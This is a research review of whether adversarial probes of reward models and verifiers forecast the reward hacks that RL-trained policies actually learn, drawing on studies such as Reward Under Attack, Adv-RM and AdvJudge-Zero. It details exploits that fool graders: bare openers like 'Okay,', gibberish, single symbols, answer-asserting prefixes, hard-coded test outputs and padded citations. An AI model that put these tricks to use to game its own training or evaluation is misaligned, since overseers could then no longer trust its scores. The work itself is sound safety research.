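# Do Reward Model Weaknesses Found by Adversarial Probing Predict the Hacks That Policies Learn?

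## What would it mean for a probe to predict a learned hack?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer only approximates what the developers want, so some bad responses score well, and a model that drifts towards those responses is reward hacking. Developers can look for weaknesses in the scorer before training starts by attacking it with edited answers, optimised strings or models built for the purpose. Few researchers have directly tested whether the weaknesses found this way are the ones the model later exploits.

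### Rewards, policies and penalties

A language model in training is called a policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Asked for the boiling point of ethanol, a policy might put 90% of its probability on answers that give 78 °C in various wordings, and the rest on wrong figures, refusals and irrelevant text. The starting policy is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. On-policy outputs are responses sampled from the policy itself rather than taken from a dataset or another model.

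A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers fit it to human comparisons of responses so that it can stand in for human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The second answer wins. The usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The Ramaphosa answer was better informed, but it was also longer and more cautious. Exploits can enter at this stage because the comparison alone does not show which of those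 properties earned the win.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to raise the score. The standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term, the KL penalty, is thus a charge for leaving the starting point, and β sets the price. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the policy may drift too far and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without any training: draw n responses from a policy and keep the one with the highest score.

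For mathematics and code, developers often use verifiable-reward training, which replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check such as a unit test or an answer matcher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such checks are narrow, although they look safer because a test either passes or fails. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give a response to a grid-colouring problem that returns stored results for three grid sizes and zero for every other input. Code like that can pass the example tests in the prompt without solving the problem. Another kind of scorer, the process reward model, is a learned model that grades each step in a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer.

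All these scores are supposed to track the true reward, the quality the developers had in mind. Nobody can observe it directly, so experiments approximate it with human ratings, known correct answers or a stronger "gold" reward model.

### From a probe's report to a habit

An exploit is a response that gets a high score despite its low true quality, however it was found. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy and inflated politeness among the common exploits in RLHF. Suppose a tester takes several hundred correct answers, replaces each with a compliment to the user ("What a wonderful question!"), and finds that the reward model scores the compliments one point higher on average. The tester has run a probe, which is an offline adversarial test of the reward model, and has found an exploit. This finding about the reward model holds whether or not a policy learns to give such compliments during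 training.

The compliment becomes a learned hack only if a policy comes to use it because training rewarded it. Training can reward a bare compliment only after the policy writes one, and the exploit's baseline frequency is how often the starting policy does so. Suppose it is one response in 1,000. The reward model scores that response above the others, so training raises its probability. The policy then produces it more often, and training raises its probability again.

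Where the process stops depends heavily on β. Liu and colleagues derive the policy that maximises the objective. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the simplest case, the policy writes only correct answers and compliments, and compliments score one point higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of a compliment grow by a factor of about 22,000, and compliments make up 96% of responses. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and compliments stay below 1%. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the same probe result can still precede a ruined policy or a nearly unchanged one, depending on β, which the probe doesn't measure.

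### Four kinds of probe

Probes differ in what the tester must have access to and in whether the result reads like something a policy might write.

| Probe | Access needed | Is the output natural text? |
|---|---|---|
| Static perturbation | None to make the edits; scores to measure their effect | Yes |
| Token attack | Usually the reward model's internal weights, for gradients | Usually not |
| Attacker policy | Scores, and the computing power to train a model | Usually |
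| Prompted loophole search | The checker's code or a description of it, and a capable model to read it | Yes, or working code |

A static perturbation probe edits an existing response in a fixed way and measures the change in score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied eight such edits to worked mathematics solutions in *Reward Under Attack*. Some edits, such as rephrasing a step, should not change the score, while others, such as pairing the solution with an unrelated question, should lower it sharply. The method takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it covers only edits chosen in advance.

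The same researchers also ran a token attack. They inserted up to 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) into flawed solutions and used gradients to adjust the tokens to raise the score as far as possible. Tiwari and colleagues describe this kind of test as a way to establish worst-case bounds. A worst case is informative about the reward model, but a policy may have almost no chance of sampling the string that produces it.

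An attacker policy is closer to ordinary training because it is also trained with reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attacker called Adv-RM, which is rewarded for responses that the target reward model scores above a threshold and a second reward model scores low. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" policy to search a frozen reward model for vulnerabilities. The Adv-RM attacker still differs from an ordinary RLHF policy because it is rewarded for disagreement between two reward models rather than for a high score from one.

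The attacker's output is not always natural either. Against one large reward model, Adv-RM settled on long text with nonsense in the middle. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies such adversarial examples, which lie entirely outside meaningful language. It also summarises earlier findings as showing that reward hacking mostly exploits surface features of meaningful language. This is some reason to be careful about treating a gibberish attack as a forecast of the hacks that policies learn.

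In a prompted loophole search, the tester gives a language model the checker, or a description of it, and asks for ways to pass without doing the task. This suits verifiers better than reward models, because people can read a verifier's code. In one of the coding environments in *SimHack*, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't show its code, and the policy can write its own version that is easy to pass. A careful reader could report this loophole without computing a gradient or training anything.

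Tiwari and colleagues add a trial run of reinforcement learning as the last tier of their diagnosis. This is a sensible stress test, but it cannot also serve as the probe, because it produces the learned hacks that an offline probe has to predict.

### Five things a probe might predict

A probe's predictive validity is the degree to which its findings match what training later produces. One might want to predict at least five different things, so we need to specify which one we mean.

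The least demanding prediction is whether the policy will hack at all. Wang and colleagues regard hacking as inevitable when a policy is optimised against a simplified reward. If they are right, a forecast of "yes" is informative only if it includes a limit, such as "within 500 steps at this β". Researchers can score yes-or-no forecasts by their AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a random case where hacking occurred above a random case where it did not (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect).

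Predicting which exploit the policy will learn is harder, but a targeted repair depends on it. In the ethanol example, the tester expects the policy to learn to give compliments. The policy might instead learn to write padded answers full of headings, if the reward model overrates those too and the policy writes them more often to begin with. The probe would then have found a real weakness in the reward model without predicting the hack that the policy learned.

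A third target for prediction is when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Repeated runs of the same training recipe reach onset at different steps, so they forecast a distribution of onset times. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, argues that blaming hacks on badly specified rewards yields little advice beyond writing better ones, and proposes studying the dynamics of training as well.

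A prediction could also cover how much damage a hack does. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, and the fall can be slight or total. Bukharin and colleagues found that policies they deliberately trained for too long often still wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. By contrast, a policy that answers every question with a compliment is useless. The size of the score increase in a probe does not distinguish these cases, because it measures the reward model's error on a response, not how much of the policy's output will come to resemble that response.

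A developer choosing between reward models may need only a ranking of how much training will exploit each one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good response and a hacked one. The share of pairs in which the good response scored higher ranged from 67.53% to 84.07% across the models, and larger models were not reliably safer. On a category of exploit labelled "hedge stripping", one of the eight scored the good response higher in only 21.43% of pairs. A ranking by average score could therefore mislead if the policy learns an exploit from a reward model's worst category, so predicting the ranking depends partly on predicting which exploit the policy will learn.

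A probe can do well on one of these and badly on another. When Tiwari and colleagues ran their token attack on a process reward model from the Qwen family, the attack failed. With 100 added tokens, the average score on the eight solutions they attacked fell from 0.658 to 0.437. But a policy trained on the same reward model reached the maximum score within 100 steps, with 0% accuracy, by writing one stock opening sentence and no mathematics. The token attack may well have measured resistance to inserted strings accurately, but as a forecast it would have wrongly suggested that the reward model resists hacking, and it did not show how a policy would hack it.

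### What a forecast is worth before an expensive run

Suppose a team's probes produce a ranked list of forty reward model weaknesses, and the team has time to repair five before a large training run. If the probes predict learned hacks, the team can start at the top of the list. Otherwise, it may spend that time on strings that no policy would ever write, and the run may fail because the policy exploits a weakness near the bottom. Repairs also carry risks. Bukharin and colleagues got the best policies by adding around 1,000 adversarial examples to a reward model's training data, and adding more made the policies worse.

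Developers currently face this choice. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

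Probing also has to use little compute relative to the training run it protects. Bukharin and colleagues report that conventional RLHF with models of 8 billion parameters took 224 hours of computing on A100 chips, while their method, with two rounds of attack and repair, took 672. With the same compute, a team could run conventional RLHF three times and look at what the policy learned. An offline probe is most justified when the planned run is far larger than the probe, or when a hacked run would do harm before anyone noticed.

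In the April 2025 first version of their paper, Bukharin and colleagues wrote that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness was to measure how long RLHF runs before hacking occurs. They had trouble applying even that measure, because human evaluation is costly and can miss small failures. It is also of limited use to the team with a list of forty reward model weaknesses, which wants the answer before the run.

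It is now possible, in at least one setting, to estimate a training run's time to hacking without executing the run. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast when hacking would take over in eight unseen recipes for a model with 4 billion. The median forecast was off by 11.3%, and the predicted order of the recipes correlated at 0.85 with the actual order. Using five actual runs of each recipe to predict five others did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

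That setting is coding with a verifier, two known loopholes and a detector for each, and the simulator still learns from real reinforcement learning in the same environment. For learned reward models, the test is still to run reinforcement learning and check for hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) hardened reward models against attack, then ran RLHF at two KL penalty settings to see whether hacking had decreased. Tiwari and colleagues likewise recommend a trial of reinforcement learning before a process reward model is deployed. The *SimHack* forecast, the clearest advance on the 2025 position, uses the smaller training runs and a sample of responses from the starting policy, with no input from an adversarial probe.

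## When the same reward models were probed and then trained against, did the findings agree?

The most direct way to test whether probing predicts the hacks policies learn is to probe a reward model, train a policy against the same model, and compare the exploits. Few researchers have done both. Tiwari and colleagues did so in March 2026 with process reward models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families. Probing and training both revealed serious weaknesses, but mostly different ones.

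### Three tests on two families of reward model

For the static perturbations, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit examples from ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions in which people have marked the errors. The four harmless edits were rephrasing, adding words, cutting words, and reordering the text within a step. The four that should lower the score were attaching the solution to an unrelated question, changing the numbers in the question, adding a false assumption to a step, and deleting the question. GPT-4o then checked that each edit worked as intended, and people reviewed the edits that changed the score by more than 0.5.

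The other two tests used problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students. In the token attack, tokens were optimised on eight flawed solutions to 2024 problems, then tested on eight solutions to 2025 problems. The reinforcement learning test trained a policy, the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems. Training used GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The process reward model supplied the only reward.

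Tiwari and colleagues also had to combine the scores of many steps into one. They used the last step's score for Skywork because it estimates the chance of eventual success. For Qwen, they used the lowest step score because its developers trained it to find the first error.

| Reward model | Mean change after rephrasing ordinary solutions | Token attack on held-out problems (100 tokens) | Reinforcement learning |
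|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Not tested | 0.305 → 0.924 | Reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8; accuracy peaked at 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7B | −0.02 | 0.320 → 0.377 | Not run |
| Qwen, 7B | −0.01 | 0.287 → 0.245 | Reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps; accuracy fell to 0% |

Only Qwen has an entry in every column. For Skywork, the static edits were tested on the larger model and the training run used the smaller one, so comparing them requires assuming that the larger model's results also apply to the smaller one.

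### Rephrasing ordinary text and rephrasing the policy's text

Rephrasing an ordinary solution changed the larger Skywork model's score by an average of only −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A team that saw this result would probably rule out style as a likely hack. In a 2025 precursor to the paper that contained only static edits, Tiwari and colleagues had concluded that process reward models are generally robust to superficial changes such as rephrasing.

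In the 2026 paper, Tiwari and colleagues repeated the rephrasing on solutions written by a policy trained against the smaller Skywork model. The solutions were to AIME 2025 problems, which the policy had not trained on. The average score on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the trained policy's solutions were rephrased. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

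Both measurements can be right if a few phrases raise the score a lot and most make no difference. Ordinary solutions would rarely contain those few phrases, so rephrasing the solutions would change their scores little on average. Reinforcement learning would fill the policy's solutions with those phrases, and rephrasing would remove them and lower the score. The average drop on the policy's text was about three standard deviations beyond the mean change on ordinary text. Ordinary text is therefore the wrong text for a static test of style sensitivity if the aim is to forecast a hack.

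This is the most useful result in the paper, but it has two limitations. The two measurements come from different reward models, and the 1.5B Skywork model might also be more sensitive to style on ordinary text. In addition, nobody rephrased the starting policy's solutions. If GPT-4o's rewording lowered the score of any solution to an AIME problem by 0.169, the starting policy's score would have dropped to 0.077, and the whole gain of 0.395 would have remained. The static results make such a large general effect unlikely, but a few dozen extra rephrasings would have settled the question.

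Hacking could account for well over 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining gain, from 0.246 to 0.472, the content component because it survives a change of wording. But it may not reflect better mathematics, since they describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and a wrong argument can keep its high score when reworded.

### The empty sentence that Qwen rewarded

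The Qwen result is clearer because the exploit is easy to see. The policy's stock response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," with nothing after it. This is close to ideal under the lowest-score rule because it makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. A ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.30 scores only 0.30.

The token attack could not have found the exploit that emerged in training, because that exploit required deleting the solution. The attack could only insert tokens between the question and a flawed solution. The worst step in that solution therefore still set the total, unless the new tokens changed how the reward model scored the later steps.

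Two other results are reasons not to treat the failed attack as a sign of robustness. First, scores fell on the solutions the attack was optimising, which suggests that extra text in that position tends to lower the score or that the optimiser was poor. Neither explanation would rule out high-scoring bad responses elsewhere. Second, Tiwari and colleagues measured the width of the high-scoring region around the optimised tokens, on the theory that a wide region is easier to exploit. At 100 tokens, Qwen had the widest region of the three models, even though the attack on it failed. They read this as a weakness specific to individual solutions.

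In hindsight, the static edits hinted at the exploit. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07 on average, so a response could score well even if it was unrelated to the problem. But none of the eight edits shortened a solution to its opening line, an easy test that would have exposed the exploit before training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already described "reasoning openers", alongside non-word symbols, as a class of attack on language models that grade answers. A list of exploits already known from other graders might have predicted Qwen's exploit better than the gradient search did.

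The other obvious hint, question shuffling, is unusable because the paper contradicts itself. The text describes Skywork as reliably penalising a solution attached to the wrong question, with changes peaking around −0.8, and Qwen as largely failing to do so. The summary statistics in the appendix give the opposite order, with a mean change of −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen. The two accounts of Skywork can't describe the same data, because with a mean of −0.20 and the reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the changes could be −0.8 or lower. The results on false assumptions conflict in a similar way. A figure caption describes Qwen as failing to detect them, but the statistics show a mean drop of 0.78. The abstract and lay summary that Tiwari and colleagues supplied for ICML 2026 do not resolve either conflict. The rephrasing results are consistent.

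### Skywork: success with both methods, by different routes

The token attack and the training run both exploited the smaller Skywork reward model. The attack's success correctly predicted that a policy would hack the model, but it's less clear that the attack predicted which exploit the policy would learn.

The optimised strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The policy wrote long, elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues attribute both to one weakness, that the reward model responds more to fluency than to logic. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, 2026) suggests a possible cause, which is that the step labels used to train these models are noisy and skewed towards positives, and the models inherit a preference for fluency and local plausibility from them.

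That may well be true, but "fluent and wrong" covers a wide range of text. Teaching the reward model to ignore strings of connectors might not have stopped it from rewarding elaborate but faulty solutions. A stricter comparison, which Tiwari and colleagues do not report, would count how often the tokens the attack used most appear in the policy's solutions before and after training.

The larger Skywork model resisted the token attack fairly well, with a gain of only 0.058 on held-out problems. This could mean that the model is harder to hack, or the result could be misleading, as it was for Qwen. Nobody trained a policy on this model, so we can't tell which.

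### The missing control run

This all assumes that the policies were hacking, and for Skywork the main evidence of that is weaker than it looks. AIME has thirty problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem, and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters might stay near that level whatever the reward. Training the same policy on the same problems with a reward for correct answers would be the natural control, but Tiwari and colleagues report no such run.

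In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based answer checker to train a policy almost five times as large. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 0.3% to 15.3%, and the experiment took about three days on 32 H100 chips. A much smaller policy trained on a single year's problems would probably have gained less. But rewarding correct answers on those same problems could have raised accuracy by teaching the policy the answers. Without a run using that reward, we can't tell from low accuracy alone whether a policy learned to hack the reward model or would never have solved AIME problems anyway.

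None of this matters much for Qwen, because an empty sentence is a hack under any definition. The conclusion about Skywork depends mostly on the rephrasing test.

### Verifiers that failed the probe and survived training

Huang and colleagues also probed and trained against the same scorers, but unlike *Reward Under Attack*, their comparison includes reward models that training did not break. Their scorers were verifiers, language models that judged whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer. In training, a rule-based checker assessed each answer first, and the verifier judged only the answers that the checker rejected. To detect hacking, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade samples of the policy's responses and compared its verdicts with the training reward.

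The probe paired 471 problems with wrong answers built from thirteen patterns, such as a single "{", gibberish, or a prefix asserting that the answer is correct. The percentages below are the share of these wrong answers each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Adversarial prefixes | Did the policy hack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes, after about 450 iterations |
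| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | None reported |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the second verifier, the parent, to make the first, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On the probe, the parent accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers in each of these three columns, but its training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. They suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the parent's weaknesses. This is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which the same kind of policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier with single symbols and gibberish. On the probe, the parent accepted symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned verifier did, and gibberish about twice as often. A KL penalty can't explain the parent's result either, because they set the penalty's weight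 to zero.

The probe also did poorly at predicting which exploit the policy would learn. On the fine-tuned verifier, adversarial prefixes had the highest success rate of the six patterns in the main comparison and gibberish had the lowest, but most of the learned hacks were gibberish or single symbols. A team fixing weaknesses in order of success rate would therefore have started with the prefixes.

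The probe did better at ranking the verifiers. Averaged over those six patterns, the acceptance rates were 22.4% for the fine-tuned verifier, 18.4% for its parent, 14.2% for general-verifier and 0.4% for xVerify, and the policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier. But with four verifiers and one hack, a random ranking would put the hacked verifier first a quarter of the time. The ranking also wasn't a forecast, because Huang and colleagues designed the patterns after watching the policy hack the fine-tuned verifier.

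The xVerify run is the exception. This verifier was chosen because it had resisted the probe, and only then was a policy trained with it. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o verdicts up to about step 550, about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. The probe result correctly predicted the training outcome, but this is only one case. xVerify also differs from the others in more than its probe scores, because it gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

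*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ranked two verifiers correctly, without using adversarial inputs. It compared how often each agreed with a panel of reference judges on ordinary responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. Training against the weaker verifier produced more hacking. In medical tasks, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The stronger verifier reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. However, two verifiers are easy to rank correctly, and the agreement rates did not indicate what the policy would write.

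### The same probe result before different training outcomes

Repeated training runs reveal a limit to what any probe of a frozen reward model can forecast. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short responses that turn a language-model judge's "No" into a "Yes". They had each judge generate likely openings for a response, without using gradients, so that the strings would resemble text a policy might write. The search was very successful when a string replaced the whole response. For the judge Qwen3-30B, at least one string worked on every wrong answer tested in MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems. The single word "Okay," was enough for 85% of the wrong answers in MATH and 87% in GSM8K.

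Li and colleagues then used this judge as the reward for GRPO, without giving the policy any of the strings. They ran ten random seeds on each dataset, and training collapsed into false positives in five runs on MATH and three on GSM8K. In the collapsed runs, the policy had learned to produce gibberish or empty responses.

Every run used the same judge and had the same probe results, so the probe could not have measured what separated the five MATH runs that collapsed from the five that stayed healthy. At best, a probe of this kind could estimate the probability of a hack. This also weakens the evidence from the surviving parent verifier above, because a single healthy run would be unsurprising if the chance of collapse was one half.

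Li and colleagues found some evidence that their search had located weaknesses the policies exploited. They fine-tuned the judge on examples that included the strings, repeated the policy training, and saw no collapses in ten runs on either dataset. This should not have helped if the strings were unrelated to what the policies exploited. But the fine-tuning data also contained realistic wrong answers, which may have accounted for part of the improvement. The drop from three collapses to none on one dataset could also easily be chance, though the drop from five to none on the other is more convincing.

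Li and colleagues also report a case where probing failed to predict hacking. A judge called general-verifier accepted strings found on other models less than 4% of the time on all four datasets, but policies still hacked it when it served as the reward. They warn that this low figure measures only how well strings transfer from other models. When they tried a different attack, which injects fragments of a chat template, the judge accepted 32% on MATH. Huang and colleagues tested a verifier of the same name with their hand-built patterns, and it accepted 18% of the gibberish and 22% of the adversarial prefixes, but they did not report hacking in training. The verifier's apparent robustness therefore depended heavily on the probe, and neither the transferred strings nor the hand-built patterns matched the training result of the team that used them.

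### A case where the probe named the hack in advance

The best agreement so far comes from an artificial setting. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained policies to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block requests from software agents. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's authorisation level, and the policy has to cite the features that determined the decision. A computer can work these out exactly, so the true reward is available for every response. It rises when the policy cites those features and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

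Arunkumar and colleagues then built deliberately flawed verifiers. One, the sufficiency verifier, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It deducts nothing for irrelevant features, so a response that cites eight when only three matter gets full marks. Before training, they used the verifiers to score explanations written to have faithful, partial or padded citations. For each verifier, they computed a selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and noted whether it tended to score too high or too low. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208 and tended to score too high. They predicted that policies would learn to pad their citations.

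The policies learned to pad their answers with irrelevant citations. Over 150 training steps, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 and 0.639, while control runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. These controls, which *Reward Under Attack* lacks, show that the policy could have improved. Training against a second verifier that also ignored irrelevant citations led to padding too, and Arunkumar and colleagues had registered their prediction of this second result in advance.

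When a language model acted as the verifier, its scores at the start of training were well above the true reward (0.884 against 0.731), so the researchers informally expected hacking. The probe correctly suggested otherwise, since it found that the verifier mostly ranked explanations correctly, with a selection error of 0.090. The policy ended at 0.865, level with the controls, though the researchers ran this only once.

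The probe worked here partly because the researchers had planted the flaw themselves and put padded explanations into the test set, so they knew where to look, unlike a team facing an unfamiliar reward model. The exploit was also easy to learn because the starting policy already padded its explanations. It cited five or six features, while policies trained on the exact reward settled at just under four, so the flawed reward only had to encourage the padding. Neither advantage was available for the empty sentence that Qwen rewarded, at least with the eight edits.

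Forecasting the amount of damage went less well. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula,

damage ≈ β · s · u

where damage is the true reward lost relative to the control, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps on which the reward differed between sampled responses, so that the policy had something to learn from. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. The formula fitted the original runs closely. But when the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software and on other hardware, the coefficients dropped to 0.565 and 0.175. For a verifier that scores too high, with s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the first fit gives a loss of 0.18 and the second a loss of 0.06. Padding appeared in every repeat with the sufficiency verifier, and its damage was positive in all ten, although only seven were clearly distinguishable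 from zero. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the precision of the weights and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it.

They found that the policy's competence affects whether the hack does damage. With the sufficiency verifier, Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Longer supervised training before the reinforcement learning made the same model more competent, and it then lost 0.087, even though the verifier and its probe result were unchanged.

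Even when a flaw is fully known, its effect on training can be hard to predict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes experiments with planted triggers that make a verifier accept a wrong answer. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. To predict these results, a tester who knew all three triggers would also have needed to know how much a policy stood to gain from each.

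## Do exploits found by attacker models resemble those of ordinary RLHF policies?

The exploits that Bukharin and colleagues describe for their Adv-RM attacker don't look much like the hacks that RLHF policies learn. Attacker policies still seem better for predicting those hacks than a gradient search or a fixed list of edits, because reinforcement learning can reach any exploit the attacker finds. But which exploits the attacker finds depends on what the researchers reward.

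### How Adv-RM finds exploits and patches them

Adv-RM uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the attacker writes a response y to a prompt x, it earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

and a much lower reward if the response misses the threshold. T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The second reward model serves as a rough substitute for the true reward.

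Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's score counts for far more than the target's. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a good answer that scores 2 on both models earns the attacker 2 − 20 = −18. An answer without punctuation that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 0.5 + 30 = 30.5, so the attacker learns to drop punctuation. An ordinary policy is trained only on the target's scores, which favor the good answer by 2 to 0.5. A KL penalty would further discourage dropping punctuation, because the starting policy rarely does so. In this example, the attacker has found a real error in the reward model that RLHF gives an ordinary policy no incentive to exploit.

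The heavy weight on R₂ also causes most of the bad writing. Under a strict definition, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above average and a gold reward model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. By that definition, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time, but only 16.4% when Bukharin and colleagues weighted the target and R₂ equally.

A filter then removes weak attacks, keeping only responses that the target scores above T(x) and whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. Each remaining response becomes the rejected response in a new training pair. The preferred response comes from the starting policy, so the pair needs no human label. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it too. After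 two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Adv-RM can miss responses that all the reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, and this limitation matters for forecasting. For example, if both reward models overrate long answers, a long answer scores high on R₂, and the attacker loses far more from that than it gains on R₁. In their synthetic experiments, the two models learned from the same data in a different order, so they would share any bias in that data.

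Those shared biases may well be the ones that ordinary policies exploit most. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) name verbosity as a common form of reward hacking, followed by formatting (such as bold text) and emojis. They point out that if 80% of the winning responses in a dataset are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Any reward model trained on that dataset could learn the same shortcut, and an attacker that searches for disagreement between reward models would then avoid it.

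### What the attacker wrote and what the over-trained policy wrote

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with an ordinary policy that they had deliberately over-optimised. In the synthetic setting, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the preference data, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The ordinary policy performed best after 50 training steps, but they trained it for 150. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored a response above one that the gold model ranked higher. Adv-RM succeeded 99.3% of the time and the over-optimised policy 8.3%. Under the strict definition, the rates were 92.9% and 2.9%.

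For Adv-RM, the researchers sampled four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the largest disagreement, but this extra optimisation is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The two policies differed mainly in what they were rewarded for. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and training the attacker took about as much computing as training a conventional RLHF policy.

They also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four people rated 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced which response.

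| Reward model | What Adv-RM found | Adv-RM's success | Over-optimised policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Responses that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | Responses without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The right-hand column probably overstates how much the ordinary policies hacked. Reward models disagree with people about some pairs of normal responses, and Bukharin and colleagues note that two similar responses can meet the success criterion by chance. They don't give a rate for the starting policy, which would have shown how much of the 20% was ordinary error. On the Skywork model, an old attack that only replaces words with synonyms also scored 20%.

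The descriptions of the outputs differ as much as the rates. The over-optimised policy had small quirks, such as too much formatting, and nothing like them appears among the attacker's exploits. The attacker's exploits were also specific to each reward model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models did not transfer to each other at all. Formatting and verbosity, by contrast, recur across many RLHF projects.

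This is decent evidence that the attacker's typical exploit differs from the policy's typical hack, but it doesn't rule out some overlap. Bukharin and colleagues do not report whether any of the over-optimised policy's responses repeated the prompt or lacked punctuation, and they do not describe the 8.3% of responses that counted as successful attacks in the synthetic setting. Their longest ordinary run was only 240 steps, and a longer one might have produced worse text. Ordinary training can produce gibberish, as Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found with language-model verifiers.

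### Attackers further from RLHF, and closer to it

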